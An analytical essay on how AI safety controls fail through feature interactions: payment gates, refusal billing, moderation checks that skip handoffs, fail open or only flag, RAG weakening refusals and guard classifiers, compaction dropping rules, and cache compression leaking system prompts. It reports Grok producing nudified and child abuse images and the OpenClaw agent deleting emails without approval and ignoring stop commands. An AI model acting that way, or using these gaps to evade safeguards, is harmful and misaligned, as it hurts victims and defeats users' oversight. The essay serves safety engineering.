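In January 2026 a company used a billing gate as a safety control. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results on X. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reports that Genevieve Oh, a researcher who analysed 24 hours of Grok's posts, counted roughly 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour. The five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 an hour. Some of Grok's images showed children, and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

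On January 9, Grok began telling X users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. A subscription to X cost $8 a month. The restriction did not apply outside X. Bloomberg reported in *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) that these features had previously been free within daily limits, and that the standalone Grok app still generated pictures for people without a subscription. An Associated Press report in The Hill, *Musk’s Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash to sexualized deepfakes*, confirmed that free users could still edit images on Grok's website and app.

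The restriction had some merit. It took the tool away from the great majority of X users, and subscribers have a payment card on file, which could help the police identify an offender. LexisNexis (2026) carried a report of a noticeable decline in explicit deepfakes after the change. Ending free access on X probably helped even with the app still open, because X was where Grok published the images to a large audience. Someone acting on a whim may not bother to subscribe, or may hesitate to make a deepfake under a traceable account.

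Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that traceability was unconvincing because people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods, and that identifying offenders afterwards does nothing to limit the model. Ashley St. Clair, whom users had targeted with such images, said that many of the accounts responsible were already verified subscribers. She also objected that the policy left victims to report each case and the police to track down the culprits. X's blue checkmark, which comes with a subscription, is also not reliable proof of identity. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the European Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, partly because it considered the checkmarks a deceptive design that could expose users to scams. X is contesting the fine.

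Governments objected mainly that the harmful function still existed. The British prime minister's office said the change turned the creation of unlawful images "into a premium service". Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said it made no difference whether the user had paid. He asked platforms to ensure that "their systems do not allow the generation of such illegal content" (Malay Mail, 2026).

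I think the governments were right about this case. A payment gate reduces the number of people who can misuse a function, but subscribers could still obtain the same images as before. The safety property "Grok never undresses a real person" failed with and without the gate, so the gate did not cancel it. The fault lay in the model and its moderation. Payment is a poor substitute for refusing to produce content a company never wants to produce. It makes more sense as an additional control on a function with many legitimate uses, where the company cannot tell in advance which requests are abusive and a record of who made them is useful.

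X soon moved in that direction, announcing measures on January 14 to stop Grok from undressing real people. It now described the rule about paying subscribers as an "extra layer of protection", according to LexisNexis' *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). The European Commission still opened an investigation on January 26. An official said X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*.

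Regulators also faced a product whose parts belonged to different companies. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12 but decided three weeks later that xAI, which makes Grok, was outside its jurisdiction. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, reports that in October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, X must assess the risks of its own service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had treated Grok as a risk, even though X had built Grok into the platform. The EU case was still undecided on December 3, the week a separate EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect.

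### Charging for refusals

Anthropic has built a safety measure into its prices. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). It now charges for these refusals in three of its five named categories: biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. It still does not charge for them in the cybersecurity category or the general category for other harms.

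Anthropic says the purpose is to "disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". Someone who sends thousands of versions of a dangerous request, hoping that the classifier will miss one, can learn from every refusal. Under the June rule, those refusals cost nothing. Refused requests count against the customer's rate limits whether or not Anthropic charges for them, so the rate limiter also slows the search. Here, billing and rate limits strengthen a classifier. Zave thought most of the telephone literature had overlooked good interactions of this kind.

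The charge alone is unlikely to stop a determined attacker. Anthropic's example of a refusal uses 412 input tokens, so 10,000 such attempts would use about 4 million, which an organised group could easily afford. The charge should be a stronger deterrent to people who send very long prompts or enormous numbers of them.

Honest customers also pay when a classifier wrongly flags their requests, so Anthropic limits the charge to categories where it measured few false alarms as of September 2026. Biology would have been a bad candidate before Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August, and the rule now depends on the classifier staying accurate. The charge might also give a router that minimises cost, including the cost of failed attempts, a reason to send biology questions to a provider that doesn't charge for refusals or one that seldom refuses. This is conjecture, but it follows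 directly from maximising λQ(R) − C(R), which has no term for safety.

### A credit that neither kind of retry can use

Falling back to another model adds a cost because each model needs its own prompt cache, which stores the processed beginning of a conversation so that later turns cost less. Bricken and colleagues report that reading from a cache costs 10% of the normal input price, while writing to one costs 125% or 200%, depending on how long the cache lasts. At the lower writing price, moving a 100,000-token conversation to a new model costs the same as 125,000 ordinary input tokens, compared with 10,000 if the new model already had the conversation cached.

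Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund of this extra cost. A refusal can come with a credit token, which the developer sends back with the retry within five minutes. The retry can either repeat the refused request unchanged, so that the new model starts afresh, or add the partial answer, so that the new model continues from there.

Two sensible restrictions then collide:

1. Some requests force the model to answer in a fixed format or to use a tool. Anthropic does not allow the retry to continue a partial answer in these cases, so the developer has to repeat the request.
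2. Sometimes a refusal arrives after tools on Anthropic's servers have already run. Repeating the request would run them again and charge for them again, so Anthropic accepts the credit only if the retry continues the partial answer.

| | No server tools have run | Server tools have run |
|---|---|---|
| No forced format or tool use | Repeat the request, or continue a partial answer if there is one | Continue the partial answer |
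| Forced format or tool use | Repeat the request | Neither form works |

In the last case the developer has to discard the credit. A retry without it goes through, but it runs the tools and charges for them again, which the second restriction was meant to prevent. Anthropic advises developers to show the cost or the error to whoever made the request rather than retry silently. The conflict affects only developers who write their own retries, because Anthropic's server-side feature and software library apply the credit automatically.

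This feature interaction costs money but doesn't affect safety, because the fallback model applies the same safeguards to the retry with or without the credit. It is also a *three-way interaction*, meaning that it appears only when all three components are present. The credit works with forced formats and with server tools, and forced formats work with server tools, so testing every pair would not reveal the conflict.

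Other components can also void the credit. The retry must match the refused request in everything that shapes the prompt and carry the same beta headers, which switch on experimental features. Stripping out the first model's earlier reasoning, as developers usually do when they retry without a credit, breaks the match. A gateway that adds a header for some models and not others can also break it, and the resulting error message wrongly suggests that the request body changed.

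## Moderation checks that run too late, in the wrong place or not at all

Even when no fallback or billing gate has changed which model answers, a moderation layer protects the user only if it checks the right text before anything irreversible happens and another component acts on the result. Developers determine all of this in configuration, often by accepting a default, and testing the classifier alone doesn't show whether these conditions are met.

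### Checks that skip the middle of a workflow

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a software kit for building an assistant out of several *agents*, each a model with its own instructions and tools. One agent can pass a conversation to another, which OpenAI calls a handoff. Developers can attach input and output checks to an agent, and tool checks to a function that an agent calls. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input checks run only for the first agent in the chain, output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool checks only for the functions they are attached to.

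Suppose an online shop builds its assistant from three agents. A receptionist reads the customer's message, an orders agent looks up and cancels orders, and a writer composes the reply. The developer gives each agent an input check and an output check, and adds a tool check to the function that cancels orders. A customer then asks to cancel an order, and the conversation passes through all three agents.

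| Text | Check that reads it |
|---|---|
| Customer's message to the receptionist | Receptionist's input check |
| Receptionist's handoff to the orders agent | None |
| Orders agent's web search and the pages it returns | None |
| Orders agent's call to the cancel function, and the result | Tool check |
| Orders agent's handoff to the writer | None |
| Writer's reply to the customer | Writer's output check |

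The developer attached six checks to the agents, but only two ran. A chain of ten agents would have twenty checks, and still only two would run.

OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that developers configure checks on each agent "because different agents often require different guardrails". That is a good reason, but it makes the first-agent rule more dangerous. The orders agent's input check might look for refund fraud, which a check written for a receptionist agent would ignore. If the developer tests the orders agent alone, it is the first agent and its check runs. Once the developer puts the receptionist agent in front of it, that check no longer runs, so adding an agent has cancelled the orders agent's protection against fraudulent requests.

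In an assistant with one agent, that agent is both the first and the last, so its two checks cover everything that passes between the user and the model. Handoffs meant that the first and last agents could be different. Call screening failed in a similar way when forwarding meant that the person who answered might not be the one the caller had dialled.

OpenAI acknowledges this gap in its documentation and advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. A tool check runs on every call to its tool, regardless of the agent's position in the chain. However, OpenAI exempts hosted tools from these checks, along with the built-in tools that control a computer, run shell commands and edit files. These include some of the most powerful tools an agent can have. Human approval applies more broadly. It pauses the run even if the tool is called after a handoff or inside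 a nested agent, and OpenAI recommends it for shell commands. The riskiest tools therefore need a different safeguard, and a developer who knows only about tool checks may leave them unprotected.

OpenAI also publishes a separate library of ready-made checks. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the version for agents checks for prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in what the model reads) before and after each tool call, but checks for personal data only in the agent's input and output. If an agent put a customer's email address into a tool call, the personal-data check would presumably not detect it.

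A check can also read the wrong kind of content. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* notes that its moderation layer evaluates the text of a response, including the web address of a generated image, but doesn't fetch the image. An image that breaks the rules can therefore pass the check if its address looks harmless.

### What has already happened when a check fires

By default, input checks in the Agents SDK run in parallel with the model, so the agent starts work before the classifier has finished checking the request. If the classifier flags the request, the software raises an error and halts the run. OpenAI warns that by then the model may already have used tokens or run tools. Halting the run does not undo those actions, so if the agent has already cancelled a customer's order, the order stays cancelled even though the customer gets an error message.

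The alternative is blocking mode, in which the model starts only after the check finishes. Blocking mode takes as long as the check and the model combined, while parallel mode takes only as long as the slower of the two, so running in parallel saves at most the duration of the check. Cloudflare estimates that its classifier typically adds about 500 milliseconds per request, and more for long ones. With a model that takes two seconds, the user would wait 2.5 seconds in blocking mode and 2 seconds in parallel mode.

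For an assistant without tools, parallel mode is a reasonable choice, provided the product holds the answer back until the verdict arrives. At worst, some tokens are then wasted. For an agent that can cancel orders, the check is worth a half-second wait. The delay grows if every step needs a check. At Cloudflare's rate, an agent that makes 20 tool calls one after another would take about 10 seconds longer, which is annoying in a conversation but probably acceptable in a task that already takes several minutes.

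OpenAI's examples in both guides explicitly set blocking mode, so developers who copy them get the safer behaviour, but a check written from scratch runs in parallel by default. The examples are supposed to stop an assistant from doing a pupil's maths homework. In the March 2026 version of *Guardrails*, one had its condition reversed and would have blocked everything except homework. Anyone who ran that example would have noticed the bug. The parallel default is harder to notice because the check returns the right result and the developer sees the expected error.

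If a moderation check finishes late, a blocked message can also remain in the conversation history, and the application will keep resending it to the model. OpenAI advises developers to add a user's message to the history only after the checks have passed.

### Streamed answers

Streamed answers are harder to moderate because a classifier needs a reasonable amount of text before it can judge. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes two ways Azure OpenAI handles this. By default, the service collects and checks a chunk of text before releasing it. With the asynchronous filter, it releases every word immediately and checks the text afterwards. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or roughly 170 English words.

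In Microsoft's own example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the model starts to recite them. When the filter detects the song and stops the stream, the user has already received all 991 characters of the text it just checked. Microsoft recommends that applications remove such text from the screen afterwards. That works reasonably well for song lyrics, but if the text contains instructions for something dangerous, the user may already have read them.

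A developer who turns on the asynchronous filter to make an application feel more responsive may also weaken their company's legal protection. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over a model's output, but text that the filter flags only after release may not qualify. In 2024 Microsoft restricted asynchronous filtering to customers it had approved for modified filtering. Its *Content streaming* suggests that Microsoft has since opened the mode to everyone who can edit a filtering policy.

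*Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a similar design, in which the default mode holds back and checks each part of the answer and an asynchronous mode is optional. OpenAI's library of checks completes all checks before displaying the answer unless developers turn streaming on. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* labels streaming "Fast but Less Safe" and warns that text that breaks the rules may appear briefly. These designs are defensible because developers must deliberately give up the protection and the documentation explains the risk.

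Cloudflare's gateway is a clearer case of cancellation. An operator can set it to block answers in a given hazard category, and it does so when the answer isn't streamed. But Cloudflare's moderation layer doesn't yet support streaming, and what happens when an application requests a streamed answer depends on which of two addresses it uses. At one address, Cloudflare checks the answer and records the verdict, but the user still receives the full text. At the other, the gateway waits for the complete answer, checks it and sends it in one piece, so the answer is moderated but not streamed. Both are feature interactions, but only the first cancels the protection. It does so without any change to the moderation settings, and turning streaming off restores the protection.

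The gateway firm Portkey treats checks on streamed answers as "informational only". When such a check fails, its gateway does not refuse, retry or fall back, so the customer's application has to respond. But the application receives the result only if the developer switches off a default setting that enforces strict compatibility with OpenAI's format. A developer who turns on moderation and streaming but leaves the other settings at their defaults therefore gets no enforcement and no check result in the response.

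### When the check cannot run

Classifiers run on servers, which sometimes crash or respond too slowly. When a check cannot run, it *fails open* if the product lets the request through and *fails closed* if the product stops the request.

Microsoft's content filter fails open. According to the April 2026 version of *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering". The 2024 and 2025 versions describe the same behaviour. The response has status code 200, which means success, but contains a nested error message indicating that the filter did not run. A gateway that checks only the status code would treat the response as an ordinary answer. Microsoft advises developers to check for the error, and a developer can make the product fail closed by withholding the answer when the error appears.

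Responses like this occur in practice. *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error* (henry_coding101, 2025), a post on Microsoft's developer forum, describes a blocklist added because the built-in filter missed a Cantonese word for wrist-cutting. The list blocked the word in users' messages, but an answer containing it came back with the note "The contents are not filtered". Nobody on the forum established the cause, though the word "always" in the title suggests a persistent fault more than a brief outage. The answer was harmless, because the model had mistaken the word for one that means clapping.

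In that response, the error appeared in the `content_filter_result` field, while a second field, `content_filter_results`, was empty. In its 2024 and 2025 documentation, Microsoft told developers to check the first field, but by April 2026 it told them to check the second. Microsoft may have changed the responses to match. If it hasn't, a program that follows the current advice would find an empty field and miss the error.

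In Cloudflare's gateway, the operator's settings determine what happens to a request when the classifier doesn't reply. If at least one hazard category is set to "block", the gateway blocks the request. If the categories are only set to "flag", the request proceeds unchecked. An operator who switches the last blocking category to "flag", perhaps only to reduce false alarms for defamation, therefore also lets requests through unchecked during an outage.

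| Service | What happens when the check cannot run | Other behaviour available |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's filter for Azure OpenAI | Answer arrives unfiltered, with an error message inside | Customer's own code can withhold the answer |
| Cloudflare, at least one category set to "block" | Request blocked | Set categories to "flag" |
| Cloudflare, categories set to "flag" only | Request proceeds unchecked | Set a category to "block" |
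| OpenAI's library of checks | Request proceeds by default | Strict mode raises an error |

*Moderations guardrails*, from DataRobot, which sells software for building and running AI systems, describes another check that fails open by default. If a check hasn't finished after ten seconds, the product allows the text unless an operator has chosen to block it.

OpenAI's library calls its default "Fail-Safe Mode" and the strict setting "Fail-Secure Mode". Locksmiths use the terms the same way. A fail-safe door unlocks in a power cut so that people can get out, and a fail-secure door stays locked. But a reviewer who thinks of railway signals, which turn red when they fail, could easily assume that "Fail-Safe Mode" blocks requests when a check can't run. The default also hides the failure, because the library reports that the check found no violation, just as it would for a harmless request. OpenAI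 gives an invalid model name as one possible cause. A misspelt name would disable the check until someone corrected it, with no outage to alert anyone to the problem.

Failing open is sometimes the right choice. Suppose a model and its filter are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently. A product that fails closed is available about 99.8% of the time, so the filter roughly doubles its downtime. A product that fails open keeps running when the filter is down, but 0.1% of requests go unchecked, which averages 1,000 a day for a service that receives a million requests daily. That is probably a good trade for a recipe assistant, since the model still has its own policy and few requests are dangerous. It would be reckless for a tool that can attack computer systems. OpenAI recommends failing closed in authorised cybersecurity work if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

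An average of 1,000 unchecked requests a day also understates the problem. Outages and timeouts come in clusters, often when a service is busy, so most of these requests may arrive within a few hours. Several checks can also fail at once. Cloudflare uses separate classifiers for hazards and prompt injection, but its moderation layer runs on a single computing platform, so one outage there could stop both.

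### Flags that trigger nothing

A classifier can correctly flag harmful content in time, yet offer no protection if nothing acts on the flag. Vendors offer flagging without blocking as a setting. Microsoft's version, "Annotate only", requires approval. According to Microsoft, the service labels harmful content in its response but does not block it. OpenAI's *Tripwires* describes an option that returns the flags to the application and leaves any action to the developer.

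Such settings are useful when a company wants to count a new classifier's false alarms before letting it block anyone, or when an application needs a gentler response than an error message. But a trial setting can stay in place after the trial ends. The team running the classifier may also assume that the application acts on the flags, while the application's team assumes that the classifier blocks what it flags.

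Defaults also differ between vendors. OpenAI's library stops a request when a check finds a violation. The open-source library from Guardrails AI logs the violation and continues by default. If a team moved its checks from OpenAI's library to Guardrails AI's without explicitly setting how to respond to violations, the same classifiers could flag the same violations without blocking any requests.

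In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged hundreds of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, but that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. In September 2025, the company introduced parental controls that can notify parents when its systems detect signs of acute distress.

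If the allegation about the flags is true, a more accurate classifier would have made little difference, because the existing one had already detected the danger. The parents describe a classifier that was not connected to anything able to respond. Blocking is not obviously the right response, since cutting off a distressed person may also do harm. A flag could instead be used to notify a parent or bring in a trained person, which is not possible if the only options are "block" and "allow".

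### Filters that miss the same requests

Adding a second filter is the usual answer to an imperfect first one. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of disallowed requests, and a request gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% get through. If the second filter misses exactly the same requests as the first, 10% get through and it adds nothing. The general formula is

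P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Two filters can cover mostly the same languages even if different companies built them. The classifier in Cloudflare's gateway supports eight languages, and in 2024 Microsoft listed eight that it had specifically trained and tested its main text filters on. Six languages are on both lists, so the lists together cover only ten. Neither includes Arabic or Swahili. Microsoft notes that its filters can work in other languages with varying quality, so they might still catch a request in Swahili, but using both companies' filters would give much less than twice the protection. Similarly, the filter missed the Cantonese word for wrist-cutting, and the model didn't understand it either.

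A small number of hard requests is enough to spoil the calculation. Suppose 90% of disallowed requests are easy, and each filter misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because they are in a rare language, and each filter misses 55% of those. Overall, each filter still misses 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 10%. Even if the filters err independently within each group, the share that gets past both is

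0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² ≈ 3.3%,

more than three times the 1% that a simple multiplication gives. Almost all of these are hard requests. A vendor that publishes only an overall miss rate for each filter has not given customers enough information to work this out.

Measuring the overlap requires running both filters on the same disallowed requests and finding the share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses. This takes a large test set. With 100 disallowed requests, the first filter would miss about 10. If the second also missed 3 of those 10, a 95% confidence interval for the overlap would run from about 7% to 65%, so the pair's combined miss rate could be from 0.7% to 6.5%. With 10,000 requests and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to roughly 27% to 33%. The test requests also need to resemble those users send, since a set written entirely in English would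 contain few of the hard cases.

These figures assume that both filters run on every request and that the product acts on their results. If the second filter fails open on a randomly chosen fraction *f* of requests, and the filters are otherwise independent, the share that gets through rises to 0.1 × (*f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.1). For *f* = 5%, that is 1.45%. If streaming means that the second filter only logs output and can't block it, *f* is effectively 1 and the share is 10%, the same as for two filters with identical blind spots.

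A tester who finds that 10% of disallowed requests get through can locate the fault by sending those requests straight to the second filter. If it misses them, both filters fail on the same requests. If it catches them, the fault is in how the stack runs the filter or uses its result.

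## Instructions and context that other components add or remove

A request can reach the intended model, with every check running, and still get the wrong answer because another component has changed the text. A model's policy comes partly from training and partly from its *context*, the text it receives with each request. The context includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer, which sometimes contradict one another), the conversation so far, and anything other software has inserted. Some components add to the context, and others cut it to save space or money. Developers may also make several changes to a model's training or instructions at once.

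### Safe models given safe documents

Many companies want an assistant to answer from a particular set of documents. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search component called a retriever finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, usually with an instruction to rely on them. The aim is to reduce invented facts and supply recent information. People might reasonably expect RAG with harmless documents to make answers safer too.

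An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. A classifier judged whether each answer was safe. Most of the models gave many more unsafe answers with the documents. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

Some of the paragraphs, such as accounts of famous malware, were themselves a problem. An and colleagues had two models screen the paragraphs and found nothing harmful in 94.7% of the sets of five. They then compared unsafe answers for the sets with and without harmful paragraphs.

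| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | Unsafe answers, safe documents | Unsafe answers, unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents were more likely to lead to unsafe answers, but they were rare. For Llama 3 8B, safe documents led to unsafe answers on about 7.5% of all questions (0.947 × 7.9%), and unsafe documents on about 1.7% (0.053 × 31.5%). So more than four-fifths of its unsafe answers followed documents that had passed the screening. Because the model had also done well when tested alone, neither the screening nor that test would have revealed the problem.

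An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and noticed two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, as when it used a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS to advise someone on evading pursuit. At other times it ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added dangerous details it had learned in training. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) found the second pattern in agents that search the web, and traced the harmful content to the model rather than the page.

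Removing the retriever restores the refusals, so this counts as a cancellation under the test used for the telephone cases. But a weakness in the model explains it equally well. An and colleagues suspect that safety training mostly uses questions without documents, and that refusal doesn't carry over well to summarising documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed, which suggests that better training can solve much of the problem. A model developer can reasonably call this a gap in training, but a shop that rents the model has to treat it as an interaction because it can't retrain the model.

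Gemma's apparent improvement is misleading, because the model refused 22.2% of harmless questions when given documents and was probably just bad at using them. The models are also old, and the experiment changed the instruction along with the documents, so it doesn't isolate the documents' effect. Still, the effect varied widely between models that received the same documents, so a developer has to test the model and retriever together.

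### Moderation verdicts that change with the documents

The added documents can also affect the moderation layer, because many classifiers are language models too. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), She, Peterson and colleagues tested whether such a classifier gives the same verdict on a question with and without documents attached. Let *g*(*x*) be the verdict on question *x*, and let *x*_RAG be the same question with the documents. The *flip rate* is the share of questions for which the two verdicts differ:

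FR = |{*x* : *g*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*_RAG)}| / |dataset|.

This is easy to calculate because nobody has to label the questions. But it does not show whether the classifier got better or worse, because a flip can correct a mistake. She and her colleagues therefore also counted *negative flips*, in which a correct verdict became a wrong one.

They tested Meta's Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's open models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which they prompted to act as classifiers. The documents again came from Wikipedia.

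| | Checking questions | Checking answers |
|---|---|---|
| Test material | 6,795 harmful questions | 54,179 answers from eight models |
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five classifiers | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Share of flips that were negative | 72% | 64% of a hand-labelled sample of 150 |

Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on questions, 24%. All the questions were harmful, and in about 90% of the flips the classifier missed a question it had caught without the documents, while in the rest it caught one it had missed. The documents therefore made Llama Guard 4 miss about 24 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 19, more harmful questions in every 100.

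A single document was enough to cause many of the flips, and adding more made little difference. Randomly chosen documents also caused flips. On harmless questions, the classifiers flipped about 14% of the time, but only a third of those flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The rest corrected false alarms. She et al. suggest that encyclopaedia text pushes a classifier towards answering "safe" whatever the question, which fits both results. However, the harmless questions came from collections designed to provoke false alarms, so there were plenty to correct.

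The classifier itself may be at fault here, even without a retriever. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that rewording a text without changing its meaning also changes verdicts. Llama Guard 3 8B, the classifier in Cloudflare's gateway, had a flip rate of 50% among texts it had confidently judged unsafe. A classifier this inconsistent would fail in many products, and a retriever is only one way to expose the weakness.

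Developers can avoid part of the problem by running the classifier on the user's question before the retriever adds any documents, so the documents can't change the result. Similarly, they can check the answer alongside the original question. Both are harder when the moderation layer sits in a gateway and the application does its own retrieval, because the gateway receives the question and documents already combined. The documents still need a separate check for hostile instructions.

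Other fixes helped less. When She and colleagues gave GPT-oss-120B more time to reason, its flip rate fell by about half a percentage point on questions and 1.5 points on answers. Telling the classifiers to ignore the documents reduced flips on answers for all five. On questions, it reduced the flip rate for three but increased the share of negative flips for four.

The results also depended on what the classifier was checking. GPT-oss-20B was the second most consistent of the five classifiers on questions but the least consistent on answers. Its flip rate on answers was highest when Gemma 7B had written them, whereas Llama Guard 2 and 4 had their lowest flip rates on Gemma's answers. A customer who replaces the main model may therefore have to retest the classifier, even if the classifier is unchanged.

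### An instruction lost during compaction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, gave OpenClaw access to her email. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can run commands on its user's computer. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. It began deleting emails in bulk and continued after she typed "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". She had to run to her computer to stop it. Her post about it had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Fortune (2026).

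Yue blamed *compaction*. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session approaches that limit, the software usually has a model summarize the earlier messages, then replaces them with the summary. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", during which the agent lost the instruction. The test was sensible, but its inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

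This is Yue's own diagnosis, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records it as such. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes another possible explanation, that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, but added, "Maybe I missed something". Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later messages telling it to stop.

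Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation under controlled conditions in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent based on GPT-oss-120B an inbox of 460 emails and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it into a summary, and a scripted user then wrote something like "Keep going" without authorising any deletion. They made 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, for a total of 100 sessions.

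| | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The instruction was still in the summary in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25, and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing. Compaction therefore accounts for most of the failures, and Yue's explanation is plausible. These rates are rough because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries.

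A missing safeguard explains the deletions just as well. The delete tool in the experiment had no separate approval step, so the only protection was the agent's reading of its instructions. An approval step outside the model would have stopped every unauthorised deletion, including the 13 that happened after the researchers repeated the instruction. VelvetShark, a maintainer of OpenClaw, similarly argues that "Prompts aren't enforcement", and that compaction is normal and the mistake is to depend on rules typed into a chat.

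### How often summaries drop rules

Wang and colleagues also tested instructions of many kinds, such as keeping the user's phone number out of files or showing a draft before sending it. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. They kept slightly more of the real instructions from software projects, but no method kept more than 28.6%. At 100,000 tokens, the original was on average 182 times as long as what remained after compaction, and the summary prompts gave priority to the current task and next steps.

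The instruction's position also mattered. In one set of tests, the best open summariser kept 36% of instructions from the first message, 57% from the middle of the session and 80% from the last message. People tend to give standing rules at the start, where a summary is most likely to lose them.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how compaction affected rule-following in seven models. Each agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No agent broke the rule while it was still visible. After compaction, agents broke it 30% of the time, compared with 47% for agents that had never received a rule. Violations rose most, by 50 percentage points, for rules particular to one company. They rose by only 6 points for actions that models already tend to refuse, such as deleting a production database. A test set limited to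 such actions would therefore have missed most of the increase.

Chen also let one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 trials for each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | Violations by DeepSeek | Violations by GLM | Violations by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rule in 7% of trials with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failure. The table supports much of this single-component explanation, but the agent still matters, because violations with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted on them. It also seems unfair to call a summariser faulty for dropping a rule if its designers asked it only to preserve the task.

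These tests probably overstate how often an ordinary user would see a violation, because Chen used very short summaries and each session ended with a request for the forbidden action. *Ghost in the Context* (2026), which studies the same kind of loss, warns that rates in public benchmarks may not match those in deployed products. It attributes the loss to rules competing with ordinary text for space.

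The obvious remedy is to store the rules outside the text that the software summarises. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and copy any lasting instructions into a separate list, which the software added back after compaction. The list kept 90–95% of the instructions, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. Chen's version, which copies known rules back word for word, used about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in the main tests. Rules in the system prompt also survived when the software left that prompt out of compaction. VelvetShark recommends keeping lasting rules in OpenClaw's memory and instruction files for the same reason.

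### Cache compression

Cache compression can weaken an instruction without changing the text of the prompt. When a model reads a prompt, it calculates two sets of numbers for each token, called a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. The serving software stores them in a *KV cache* so the model doesn't have to recalculate them. The cache grows with the length of the text and takes up a lot of memory, so engineers have devised ways to discard the entries that seem least important.

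Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five such methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They gave each model a system prompt containing a defence, which told it not to reveal its instructions, and a directive, which told it how to answer. They compressed only the system prompt's cache, then simply asked the model to repeat its instructions.

As more of the cache was discarded, the models generally kept following the directive but began to reveal it. At very high compression they leaked less again, because too little of the directive remained to reproduce. Intermediate compression was therefore the most dangerous, because the models could still use the directive but not the instruction to keep it secret.

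The main cause was that the methods discarded unequal shares of the defence and the directive. One method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones and drops everything between. When the defence came before the directive, StreamingLLM dropped most of the defence. Reversing the order protected the defence better but made the models worse at following the directive.

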